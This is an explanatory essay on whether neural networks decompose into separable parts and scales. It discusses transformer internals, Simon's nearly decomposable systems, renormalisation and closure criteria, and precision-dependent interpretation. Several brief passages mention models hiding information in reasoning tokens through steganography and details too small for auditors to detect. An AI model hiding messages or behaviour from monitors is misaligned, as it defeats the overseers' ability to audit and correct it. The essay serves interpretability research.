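# Modularity and Separation of Scales in Neural Networks

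## What does it mean for a network to have separate parts and separate scales?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which an automated training process sets. Because nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, researchers who want to know how it produces its outputs have to infer that procedure by examining the network's internals. The field that does this, mechanistic interpretability, depends on the hope that those internals can be divided into parts a person can study.

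Modularity is the claim that different functions depend on different, separable parts of the network, so that a researcher can study one part without the others. Separation of scales is the claim that fine details can vary within some range without materially changing a chosen coarse behaviour, so that a researcher can describe the behaviour without the details. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as breaking a network into parts and studying them in isolation, and asks where the boundaries between the parts are. A given network may not have such boundaries.

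### Inside a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then keeps one running vector for each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream at any point is therefore the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and a contribution stays there until a later layer cancels it.

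Each layer has attention heads and an MLP block. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

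Training raises the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, 4.6 nats if it gives one in a hundred, and about 10.8 nats if it guesses blindly among 50,000 tokens. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott points out that the average combines many potentially separate things, such as parts of speech, basic grammatical constructions and similarity of meaning. A low loss therefore shows that the model predicts well, but not how the network divides the work among its parts.

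Researchers have a few ways to test this. Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Presumably some pattern of activity inside it, called a *representation*, stands for the fact that the subject is plural. A researcher can look for this pattern by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to tell plural subjects from singular ones using the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, because probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress.

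To find out what a component causes, researchers have to intervene on it. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to a neutral value such as its average, to see which behaviours fail. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", saves the activity of one component, and inserts it into the run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", that component was carrying the number of the subject. A *circuit* is the small set of components, with the connections between them, that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines it more loosely as the part of a model that does some understandable computation.

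### Four examples, of different kinds

Under the hypothesis, a researcher could study each of the following without studying the others.

- Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has already contained "Ortega Prize" and "Ortega" turns up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Prize".
- Name-tracking circuits work out which person a sentence still needs. After "Priya and Tom arrived, and Tom handed the keys to", the likely next word is "Priya", and the model has to use the fact that Tom has already appeared twice.
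- Encodings of a chess position appear in networks that train on written lists of moves. Such a network never receives a picture of the board, yet a probe can read from its internal activity which piece stands on which square.
- Grammatical parsing is the job of settling which words belong together and which forms must agree, as "keys" and "are" do across the intervening "cabinet".

Of these four examples, induction heads and name-tracking circuits are mechanisms, a chess encoding is content, and parsing is an ability, so "independent" means something different for each kind. A mechanism is independent if it keeps working the same way when the rest of the network changes. Content is independent if one can read it, and perhaps alter it, without knowing what computed it. An ability is independent if damaging it leaves other abilities intact.

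The methods of discovery also differ. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which starts from a network's components and looks for their roles, from concept-based work, which starts from a concept and looks for components that correspond to it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by reverse engineering very small transformers. A researcher who looks for a chessboard in a network has decided in advance what to look for, so a positive result is less informative about how the whole network divides into parts.

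### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

The standard account of what makes something a "part" comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon asked why scientists can treat very complicated things, such as a cell or a star, as simple units. He answered that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak, but not negligible, between parts.

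Simon's example is a building. Its outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Several days later, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

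We can make a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference, listing cubicles from the same room together. The large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In a system like this, each room behaves almost independently of the rest in the short run. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only in an aggregate way, roughly through their average temperatures rather than the state of each cubicle.

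Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, and that the share shrinks as the tolerance ε becomes stricter, but he held that they are far from rare in nature. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree, and two researchers using different tolerances can disagree about the same network without either being wrong.

The idea carries over to a transformer if we replace the flow of heat with the effect that one component has on another. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions at great distances, so physical closeness no longer shows which components belong together. Likewise, heads many layers apart in a transformer can communicate through the residual stream, and a part need not match any unit on the architecture diagram. Sharkey and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that networks do not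 naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. A better candidate for a part may be a subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream that need not line up with individual neurons.

The stream is hard to describe as nearly decomposable because all of a transformer's layers communicate through it. Simon made an exception for consumption in his account of the economy for much the same reason, since consumers have strong links to most industries at once. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head works in a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Two heads can therefore easily write to subspaces that do not overlap, in which case they do not interact. But the stream is also crowded, which encourages components to share subspaces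 during training. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are 100 upstream neurons for every dimension.

A different worry is nonlinearity, meaning that effects need not be proportional to causes. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on the 1962 paper, objects that small initial differences in nonlinear systems can lead to large differences in outcome, which casts doubt on the attempt to disentangle the influence of connected subsystems. Transformers are nonlinear in both their attention weights and their neurons, so a weak link between two parts does not guarantee a weak effect on the output.

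### What a bridge engineer can ignore

An engineer can design a safe bridge without quantum mechanics, even though the steel consists of atoms that obey it. The load a girder can bear depends on a few measurable quantities, such as stiffness and strength, and countless arrangements of atoms produce the same values. Describing the steel by these quantities instead of its atoms is an example of *coarse-graining*, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but still predicts the behaviour of interest.

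Physics relies on separation of scales nearly everywhere. Wilson (1979) observed in *Problems in Physics with Many Scales of Length* that events of very different sizes generally have little influence on one another, which is why a theory of ocean waves can treat water as a continuous fluid and ignore its molecules. His main subject was exceptions such as water at its critical point, 647 kelvin and 217 atmospheres, where the distinction between liquid and gas disappears. Near that point, water contains droplets and bubbles of every size from single molecules upwards, and a theory that leaves out any of those sizes fails. In the simple model of a magnet that Wilson uses, holding a single atomic spin in place at the critical temperature magnetises the whole lattice. The same substance can therefore have separate scales under some conditions but not others.

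Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to bring the property to neural networks, where the fine details might be individual weights and the coarse behaviour might be performance on some task. They stress that any statistical system can be coarse-grained, but only in some systems do the omitted details make no difference to the behaviour of interest once the coarse description is known.

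Simon's building has both separate parts and separate scales, which may be why people conflate the two properties. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room, rather than one per cubicle, is enough to describe the whole building. Some other systems have only one of the two properties.

A gas can stay at the same temperature while the speeds of its individual molecules vary enormously. Yet Simon classes a gas as a "flat" hierarchy, one whose only parts are its many molecules. The molecules in a thin gas barely interact, so they are separate by the test of weak ties, but none does a distinct job, as a module for grammar would.

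A computer program can have separate parts without having separate scales. For example, a program might check passwords in a self-contained routine. On the x86 processors in most desktop computers, the short instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit. Flipping that bit in the routine makes the program admit anyone who types a wrong password and lock out everyone who types the right one. The change reverses the routine's coarse behaviour but leaves it just as separate from the rest of the program.

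A reader of *Renormalization Redux*, an essay that proposes studying networks with the physics of coarse-graining, raised a similar problem. If you had chemical readings from every point in a tiger, but with the locations scrambled, could the physicist's methods reveal the differences between its tissues, or only its overall thermodynamics? The reply was that physicists do something comparable for impurities in metals, by modelling the nearest few individually and averaging over the distant ones. A similar approach might work for networks, but someone would still have to find the equivalent of the impurities.

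### Four meanings of "scale"

In news about AI, "scale" usually means the number of parameters in a model, which is better called "size". Even when "scale" means a level of detail, it has at least four different senses, and people switch between them.

One meaning of "scale" is the size of the part being studied, which can be a neuron, an attention head, a circuit, or the whole network. This meaning is the closest to Simon's example of rooms divided into cubicles.

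Scale might also correspond to depth. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, suggests that earlier layers may track more superficial relationships between tokens while later layers represent more abstract ones. This is intuitive but uncertain. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's koan*, describes a patching experiment which suggests that, for a suitable class of examples, the early layers integrate all the context and the later ones only post-process it. That would make the last layers no more "high-level" than the middle ones.

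"Scale" can also mean the length of text over which something stays relevant. Greenspan and colleagues contrast features that change slowly, such as setting, speaker, topic and emotional tone, with grammar, syntax and the meaning of individual tokens.

The last meaning, *precision scale*, applies to explanations more than to networks. It is how much of a model's predictive performance an explanation has to account for. Vaintrob notes that simple statistics of short word sequences already recover most of the loss, while at the other extreme an explanation would have to cover each obscure quotation the model has memorised.

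These orderings rank the same examples differently. An induction head is tiny, so it ranks near the bottom by size, but it can copy from far back in the text, so it ranks fairly high by text length. Grammar ranks low by text length but may draw on components throughout the network. A chess encoding sums up an entire game but may occupy a modest subspace at a single token position. Calling induction "low-level" and parsing "higher-level" therefore means choosing one ordering over the others. Whether the four examples belong on a single scale is an open question, and Greenspan and colleagues treat the relation between candidate scales as a core unsolved problem.

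### What hangs on the answer

If both claims are true of language models, researchers can study a model one part at a time. A team can work out one circuit and expect its account to hold whatever others learn about the rest of the network, and accounts of different circuits can be combined. A developer could remove a dangerous ability without wrecking useful ones. Greenspan and colleagues hope for a stronger result, a guarantee that disturbances in the details an account leaves out cannot shift a safety-relevant behaviour by more than a stated amount.

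Without modularity, every account of a circuit depends on unknown conditions in the rest of the network, and ablations become hard to interpret because removing one part disrupts others. Coarse laws might still hold, as they do for a gas, but they may be of limited use. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay that compares the two styles of research, argued that an entropy-like quantity is almost certainly too coarse to guarantee that the next token is harmless.

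Without separation of scales, details too small for an auditor's tools to detect can change what a network does. An auditor could know exactly which part of the network handles a task and still miss the small change that reverses it, as with the password routine. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of steganography, in which a model's written reasoning carries hidden information in tokens that look random.

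The separation could easily be partial. One participant in the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought that models plainly have real structure, citing induction heads and a neuron for French, but also found them very messy and did not know how to reconcile the two. Vaintrob points out that the forces of physics operate at temperatures many orders of magnitude apart, and doubts that AI has such a convenient separation. He guesses that some simple circuits may separate from their surroundings almost that cleanly, but that most phenomena will not. If he is right, the hypothesis is true in some cases and false in others, and we can learn little about grammar from a result about induction heads.

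## How can separation of scales be stated precisely enough to test?

The definition of separation of scales allows fine details to vary "within some range" without "materially" changing a coarse behaviour. To test this, researchers must specify the range, the behaviour and a number for the largest change that counts as immaterial. Several groups are trying to adapt renormalisation, a method physicists use to work out which details matter at large scales, to neural networks. Others use information theory to ask whether the fine details help to predict what happens at the coarse level.

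### Renormalisation in a row of magnets

The one-dimensional Ising model is a long row of tiny magnets, called spins, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to point the same way, and heat disrupts this alignment. The coupling K measures how strong the tendency is relative to the heat. The odds that two neighbours agree are e^(2K) to 1. At K = 1 the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so neighbours agree 88% of the time. At K = 0 neighbours have no influence on each other, so they agree half the time.

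The first step of renormalisation is to coarse-grain, which here means we stop tracking every second spin and work out how strongly the remaining ones influence each other. In a row of three spins, the outer two disagree only if exactly one of them disagrees with the middle spin. So if neighbours disagree with probability p, the outer spins disagree with probability p′ = 2p(1 − p). At K = 1, p is 0.12 and p′ is 0.21.

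We can turn this into a rule for the coupling. The probability that neighbours agree minus the probability that they disagree is 1 − 2p, which equals tanh K. A line of algebra shows that 1 − 2p′ = (1 − 2p)², and therefore

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The second step is to rescale. The surviving spins are twice as far apart as before, so we double the unit of distance. The thinned row then looks like the original, except that K′ has replaced K. We can repeat both steps as often as we like. A coupling of 1 becomes about 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. After these four rounds, neighbours in the thinned row were originally sixteen places apart, and they agree only 50.6% of the time. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2018) draws the standard conclusion that the coupling weakens with each round until the spins no longer interact, so the row has no phase transition,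 meaning there is no temperature at which it abruptly becomes magnetic.

K stays the same from step to step at only two values, zero and infinity, which are called *fixed points*. Near zero, a small coupling shrinks very quickly (0.01 becomes 0.0001). Physicists call a quantity that shrinks with repeated steps *irrelevant*, one that grows *relevant*, and one that does neither *marginal*. Near infinity, where almost all the spins agree, the small probability of a broken link roughly doubles at each step, so it is relevant. Whether a quantity is relevant therefore depends on which fixed point the system is near.

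The same calculation shows how a detail can stop mattering. Adjacent spins agree 92% of the time in a row that starts with K = 1.2 and 88% of the time in one that starts with K = 1, a difference that is easy to measure. After five steps the couplings are about 0.003 and 0.0002, so someone who could see only every thirty-second spin would find it very hard to tell the rows apart. Physicists call it *universality* when many different microscopic systems end up at the same fixed point like this.

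### A limit on what the details can do

Greenspan and colleagues describe what a similar procedure for neural networks would need to take in and return. It would take in a set of features, which can be any variables computed from the network's inputs, weights, activations or gradients that capture meaningful structure. It would also need a notion of scale, with a cutoff between fine and coarse, and at least one *observable*, a measurable quantity with an error budget, such as the model's performance at predicting the next token or the result of a test for deception. The procedure would return a smaller set of features, a ranking of them by their contribution to the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything it left out. In the Ising row, the features are the spins, the scale is distance, and the observable could be how often two distant spins agree. The error is zero because the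 thinned row reproduces the statistics of the surviving spins exactly.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cutoff. An *implicit* cutoff arises in training, because a network with finite resources and a finite dataset learns structure in the data only down to some resolution. Possible signs of this include directions in activation space along which activity hardly varies. An *explicit* cutoff comes from the researcher's tool. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The size of the dictionary sets the cutoff. A small dictionary may have one feature for scientists, which splits in a larger dictionary into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The explicit cutoff should be no finer than the implicit one, since a finer tool will draw distinctions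 that the model never learned.

The criterion itself is short. Split the state of the network into a coarse description c and the remaining details d, and let X be the observable. Scales separate, for this X and a tolerance ε, if

|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for every c and every pair of details d and d′ in the permitted range. In words, changes confined to the irrelevant directions cannot move the observable by more than ε. Greenspan and colleagues explicitly want this to cover perturbations that are improbable but potentially catastrophic.

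Suppose X is the probability that a model gives to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", c is the activity along one direction that encodes whether the subject is plural, and ε is 0.05. If d is everything else in the residual stream at that position, the claim that c determines X to within ε is almost certainly false, because d includes the information that a verb is likely to come next. A researcher could make the claim true by adding variables to c, narrowing the range of d or raising ε. Saying that a network "has" separation of scales is therefore meaningless without specifying c, the range of d and ε. A smaller ε usually requires more variables in the coarse description c, which is how the criterion connects to precision scale.

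### Average case and worst case

The criterion above is a worst-case bound because it has to hold for every permitted change to the details. An average-case bound requires only that typical changes have small effects, or that large effects are rare under some probability distribution.

A worst-case bound can be much larger than an average-case bound. Imagine that a model gives a harmful answer if some internal score rises by 0.5, and that 10,000 details each raise or lower the score by 0.001. If these changes are random and independent, they mostly cancel, so their total is typically around 0.1 and reaches 0.5 less than once in a million cases. But if they all raise the score, the total is 10, twenty times the threshold. An average-case bound would be adequate for ordinary use of this model, but it would not protect against an attacker who can choose the details or a training process that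 happens to line them up.

Greenspan and colleagues want to address the worst case using a property they call *hierarchical conditional independence*. It requires that, at each level of description, the coarse variables summarise everything about the finer variables that matters at coarser levels still. If S₀ is the finest level, S₁ a coarser one and S₂ coarser still, then once we know S₁, also learning S₀ should not change our predictions about S₂.

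Simon's building nearly has this property, because a room's average temperature can stand in for the readings from its cubicles. If we grouped the rooms into floors, with better insulation between the floors, each floor's average could eventually stand in for the averages of its rooms. Physicists often obtain the property by keeping interactions short-ranged at each step, which limits how far a small fluctuation can spread.

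However, conditional independence is probabilistic. It describes the states a system tends to enter, so an approximate version can hold in nearly all of them and still fail badly in a few. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They think a probabilistic bound is reasonably achievable, but their ideal is a strict limit on the effect of every omitted component. Their paper, whose title describes work "towards" worst-case guarantees, does not yet reach that limit.

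Researchers can already run a weaker test of the criterion by perturbing a network along the directions they believe to be irrelevant and measuring how much the observable changes. A single large change refutes the claim, but small changes, however many, support only an average-case claim unless a mathematical argument rules out large changes in the untested cases.

A refutation can also have several causes. Greenspan and colleagues list a scale that does not match the network's own hierarchy, a badly placed cutoff, and a measure of relevance that ignores detail necessary for the computation. They add the *dangerously irrelevant* feature, which is well known in physics. Such a feature shrinks under coarse-graining, so a procedure that ranks features by growth will discard it, even though its fluctuations affect large-scale behaviour.

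### Does the finer level improve the forecast?

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define a self-contained level without using renormalisation. They start with a computer that executes the command c = a + b. The value of c depends only on the values of a and b, not on other details of the machine, such as the spin of the electrons in its transistors. They ask when other systems, including natural ones, have levels that are self-contained in this way.

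Let X be a process described in full detail and Z a coarse-grained version of it. Z is *informationally closed* if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for futures of every length. Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation holds when someone who has seen only the coarse history can predict the coarse future as well as someone who has seen everything.

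For example, suppose each day is dry, drizzly or very wet, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. The coarse description records only "dry" or "rain". If drizzly days and very wet days are each followed by a dry day 30% of the time, the coarse level is closed, because the kind of rain makes no difference to whether tomorrow is dry. If the figures are 40% for drizzly days and 10% for very wet days, it is not closed.

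*Causal closure* concerns control rather than prediction. Rosas and colleagues define it using two minimal models that forecast the future of Z. One groups together all coarse histories that lead to the same forecast, and the other groups detailed histories in the same way. If the groups in the two models match one to one, the coarse level captures every distinction that affects Z, so someone can control Z without knowing the finer details. Engineers control flowing fluids in this way through pressure and viscosity, as Quanta Magazine (2024) notes. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent, even though matching models sound like a stricter requirement than equal forecasts.

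The proof that causal closure predicts the effects of an intervention holds only if X describes the system completely. Otherwise, the prediction is a best guess from the available data. AI researchers can meet this condition more easily than neuroscientists because they can record every activation in a network. But an intervention such as activation patching can push the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and closure measured on ordinary text may not hold in those states.

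Closure can also be trivial. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is closed, since nothing helps to predict it. Anil Seth, one of the co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description does not by itself amount to emergence, and that one also wants to say something about how the levels relate. The group therefore adds *computational closure*, which requires that the minimal model of the coarse process be a coarse-graining of the minimal model of the detailed one. This connects their work to renormalisation, because simplifying the data and then building a model gives the same result as building a model and then simplifying it. For coarse descriptions that depend only on the current state, informational closure implies computational closure, but not the other way round.

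One of their illustrations is a machine made up of two independent machines side by side, each of which passes the test of computational closure. Closure can therefore result from ignoring a separate part as well as from ignoring fine detail, and passing the test does not show which. A researcher who wants to know whether a network has separate scales, rather than separate parts, has to check what the coarse description leaves out.

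Closure and the ε criterion can also disagree. Closure concerns whether a level's own state is enough to predict its future, while the ε criterion concerns whether a chosen observable is preserved. Exact closure has no tolerance, but researchers would test it by measuring an average. If a hidden detail reverses a model's otherwise predictable yes-or-no decision once in a million steps, the coarse level is not exactly closed. Yet knowing the detail improves the forecast by only about 0.00002 bits per step, which would be very hard to distinguish from zero in real data. Under the worst-case form of the ε criterion, the same detail would count as a complete failure.

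It is also unclear what "future" means inside a network. Rosas and colleagues study processes that unfold over time, and their case studies include spin models, random walks and neural models of memory, but no language models. In a language model, time could run along the tokens of a text or up through the layers, and a description that is closed in one sense may not be closed in the other.

### What physics supplies and networks may lack

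The Ising calculation is easy largely because the row is local: each spin interacts only with its two neighbours. When we drop a spin, we have to correct only the link between the spins on either side. Even in physics, this locality is easily lost. Greenspan and colleagues point out that removing spins from a two-dimensional Ising grid produces an exact but highly non-local description, in which distant spins interact directly. Cutting those long links restores locality, but the description then no longer preserves the observables exactly.

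It is unclear what "near" means in a neural network. The word could refer to adjacent tokens, inputs related in the structure of language, or inputs that the network represents similarly. Distance along the text is a poor measure of nearness because attention heads can link tokens that are far apart.

Physics also supplies an ordering of details from fine to coarse, usually by distance or energy. Some AI systems have a similar ordering. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by removing noise in stages, and the noise level orders details from broad composition to fine texture. Developers do not train language models along any such axis. *Renormalization Redux* names at least three candidate scales for networks in general: width (the number of neurons per layer), depth (the number of layers) and some characteristic scale of the data. It leaves open how these relate. In physics the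 choice often matters little because many different schemes lead to the same large-scale theory, but nobody has shown that this is true of networks.

The most pointed objection came from a commenter on *Renormalization Redux* who works in field theory. Calculations in that field often give infinite answers if they include particles of arbitrarily high momentum, so physicists impose a *regulator*, such as a maximum momentum. The answer is then finite but depends on the maximum they chose, so they absorb this dependence into constants that they have to measure in experiments anyway. The commenter counts only this last step as renormalisation, and it makes no sense without a regulator. The regulator also needs a justification, typically that the theory was only meant to apply at low energies. So what is the regulator in interpretability, and what justifies it?

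The reply was that a lattice can play this role, since its spacing is a natural smallest distance, and that the team hoped to find similarly natural scales in real AI systems. This concedes that they had not yet found such scales. A network has finitely many weights, so there are no infinities to remove, and anyone can impose a cutoff by dropping the smallest directions in activation space. But we still need a reason to believe that those directions do not matter.

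Another commenter doubted that such a reason could come from inside the network. The obvious test of importance, whether something affects the predicted tokens, counts too much as important. If a model goes off on a tangent and then returns to the subject, the tangent changes many tokens but perhaps nothing that anyone cares about. The ε criterion addresses this by having a person choose the observable. That makes the claim testable, but a guarantee then covers only the behaviours somebody thought to list.

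Greenspan and colleagues expect a rich analogy between modern networks and renormalisable field theories, but they do not claim that the networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. They expect rigorous separation of scales to appear first in toy models and under restricted conditions. Their paper is a research agenda, so its value depends on how well the method works on trained networks.

### Renormalisation on trained networks

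So far, attempts have used much simpler systems than language models. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and Marsili (*Abstraction requires breadth*, 2024) studied deep belief networks, an older type of layered network. They derived a fixed point that should describe a fully abstract representation, one that no longer depends on the particular data. The deep layers came closer to this fixed point as they trained the networks on broader data. If this carries over to other architectures, depth alone does not determine how coarse a layer's description is, and the same architecture could have different scales after training on different data.

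Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, offer the most developed theory. They start from infinitely wide networks, which are mathematically tractable because their outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. In this limit, one can break down anything the network might learn into numbered patterns, called modes, and the network's bias towards mode k falls off as a power of k. This provides the missing ordering by scale, in which the fine details are the modes the network is least biased towards.

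In the simplest version, the network learns a fraction λ/(λ + κ/P) of each mode, where λ is the strength of the mode, P is the number of training examples and κ is the amount of noise in training. It therefore learns strong modes almost completely and weak ones hardly at all. In one simulation, with 1,000 examples and κ of about 4, the crossover from strong to weak comes at about the hundredth mode. The procedure averages over the weakest modes, rescales the rest, and repeats until it reaches the crossover.

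Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a weak interaction between the modes, of the kind that a finite width or a different loss function would produce. Because the interaction is not local, it has a range of growth rates under renormalisation instead of a single rate. They call this range a *scaling interval*. One can safely call an interaction irrelevant only if the whole interval lies below zero.

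The theory makes testable predictions. It predicts how to adjust two settings so that a system trained on 500 examples would behave like one trained on 1,000, and in simulation the average errors matched mode by mode. The paper also reports that the effect of the interaction fades as the dataset grows, so networks that differ on small datasets become more alike on large ones. This is a form of universality, though the differences fade slowly enough to matter at realistic dataset sizes.

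These results do not yet extend to language models. The theory covers networks close to the infinite-width limit, with strong regularisation (a penalty that discourages fitting the training data too closely), and in that regime it cannot be used to distinguish training error from test error. The simulations follow the idealised learning process that the theory assumes. The paper states that a similar derivation should apply to transformers, but leaves the comparison with real-world networks for future work. The theory's predictions are averages over possible datasets and the randomness of training, so they could not support a worst-case bound on any individual model.

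Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, merged the neurons of a trained network. They studied *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get new examples right. Their network has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and adds two numbers modulo 97, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. They trained it in 30 separate runs on half of all possible pairs. Every run reached 99% accuracy on the other half between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

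Neurons in a hidden layer have no positions, so "adjacent" has to be defined. Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of neurons interacts in affecting the loss. The interaction is strong if both neurons respond to the same inputs and push the output in similar directions. They then arranged the neurons in a row so that strongly interacting ones tended to sit close together. The resulting locality is weak. The closest 2.5% of pairs interact on average 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant 2.5%, whereas in the Ising row only nearest neighbours interact directly.

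Next they merged adjacent neurons in pairs, turning 500 neurons into 250 blocks. They summarised the interactions before and after merging by two couplings, K₁ for nearest neighbours and K₂ for next-nearest neighbours. They repeated this for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay (which keeps weights small), and fitted a linear rule that converts the old couplings into the new ones near the moment of grokking. Under this rule, differences along one direction grow by a factor of 1.57 with each merge. Along the other they grow by a factor of 1.62 and change sign, which Chen and colleagues attribute to keeping only two couplings.

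These growth factors give five exponents that describe how quantities such as the variation between runs should change around the transition. Direct measurements agreed with them to within 10%. That is impressive for such a crude summary of 500 neurons, but only a handful of the 65 points have much influence on the fit, which gives full weight to the central combination, 0.21 to its neighbours in training time and 0.05 to its neighbours in weight decay. Another limitation is that the rule describes a single merging step, while the Ising argument requires a step that can be repeated many times.

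The most important finding for separation of scales is that both directions grow, which makes them relevant. Chen and colleagues found no irrelevant directions, so their experiment did not identify any detail that one could safely ignore. This is weak evidence against separation, because they tracked only two numbers and any irrelevant directions could be among those they dropped. They also looked at the moment of transition, where Wilson's example of water at its critical point suggests separation is least likely to hold. Their network has about 145,000 weights and performs a single arithmetic task. It has no attention heads or residual stream, and it never has to track names or grammar while doing something else.

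## Does the answer depend on how exact an explanation must be?

With a smaller tolerance ε in the criterion for separation of scales, the coarse description usually needs more variables. Similarly, Dmitry Vaintrob thinks we can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, an idea a colleague named *Dmitry's koan*. If Vaintrob is right, whether a circuit is separate from the rest of a network may also depend on the precision we demand.

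### Too coarse and too fine

At one extreme, word-sequence statistics recover most of a language model's loss using only a table of how often each token follows each run of two or three others. Suppose, for illustration, that blind guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, the table has a loss of 4, and the trained model has a loss of 2. The table then recovers 6.8 of the 8.8 nats between blind guessing and the trained model, or 77%. Yet *Dmitry's koan* points out that the table predicts text worse than GPT-1, a small model from 2018, so it can hardly count as an explanation of a much larger model.

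At the other extreme, an explanation would have to cover every bit of noise in the weights, so it would mostly describe the accidents of one training run. Some of this noise comes from the data, which contain typing errors and are only a finite sample of all possible text. Some comes from training, because the final weights depend on random starting values and on the order of the examples. No amount of training removes all the error, because a network whose neurons compute straight-line pieces can only approximate a smooth curve.

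One compromise is to explain everything that lowers the training loss, but this would require a separate explanation for each training example the network has memorised, since each lowers the loss slightly. Networks seem to need only a fraction of their weights for general rules, and they can use the spare capacity to memorise individual examples. We could instead explain only what lowers the loss on new text. This would exclude memorised examples that occur only once, but not a line of fan fiction that a few dozen readers have posted around the internet, since the line will probably appear in the new text too.

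### Rules and exceptions

Memorisation and generalisation are therefore two ends of a range. Vaintrob's sequel, *The generalization phase diagram*, uses French verbs as an example. Regular verbs follow a rule and irregular ones have to be learned one at a time, but both kinds appear in any large collection of French, so comparing training loss with test loss does not distinguish them. *Efficiency*, the amount a circuit improves performance relative to its complexity, does. The rule for regular verbs is more efficient, so a programmer short of memory would keep it and drop the irregular verbs.

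The essay also describes an artificial task in which the right explanation changes with the precision required. A program receives a string of ten characters from an alphabet of 100 symbols and has to answer "yes" if the string begins with any prefix on a certain list, and "no" otherwise. The list has one prefix of one character, 100 of two characters, 10,000 of three, and so on up to ten characters, and no prefix begins with another. The prefixes of each length cover exactly 1% of all strings.

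A program that always answers "no" is wrong 10% of the time. Storing the one-character prefix reduces the error to 9%. Getting to 8% takes another 100 prefixes, 7% takes another 10,000, and eliminating errors takes about 10¹⁸ in total. So the explanation is a single rule if we accept an error of 9%, but a table with 10,101 entries if we accept only 7%. Vaintrob deliberately made the task naive, and the steps in a real network are probably much less sharp.

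### Degrading a model on purpose

Vaintrob's remedy is to treat precision as a setting that researchers vary in their experiments. He calls the procedure *natural degradation*, and it has four steps:

1. Measure the loss of the trained model and of the same network with random weights.
2. Choose a loss between the two. This is the precision scale.
3. Find a random setting of the weights that is close to the trained one but has the chosen loss.
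4. Repeat the interpretability experiment on this degraded model.

*Langevin sampling* makes the third step feasible despite the enormous number of possible settings. The computer repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, adds random noise, and pulls the weights gently back towards their trained values. The inverse temperature, β, controls how strongly the loss affects the weights relative to the noise. Lowering β lets the weights reach settings with a higher loss. According to *Dmitry's koan*, the process takes more computation than fine-tuning a model but less than retraining it.

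Almost any damage to a trained network raises its loss, but random noise in the weights should, in principle, destroy the least efficient circuits first. Noise makes the weights wander, mostly toward the kinds of settings that are most numerous. A circuit that works only when many weights have precise values exists in a tiny share of the nearby settings, so noise will destroy it unless the circuit lowers the loss enough to compensate.

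Snapshots from earlier in training would give a different order. *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* explains this using networks that do modular addition. A circuit that memorises one sum is simple but helps with only that input, while a general circuit is more complex but helps with every input. A network therefore learns memorised sums first, and also loses them first when it is degraded. Vaintrob reports observing this in experiments with Nina Panickssery. The essay's general picture of a network as a collection of circuits that switch off one by one is a simplification, as the word "cartoons" in the title indicates.

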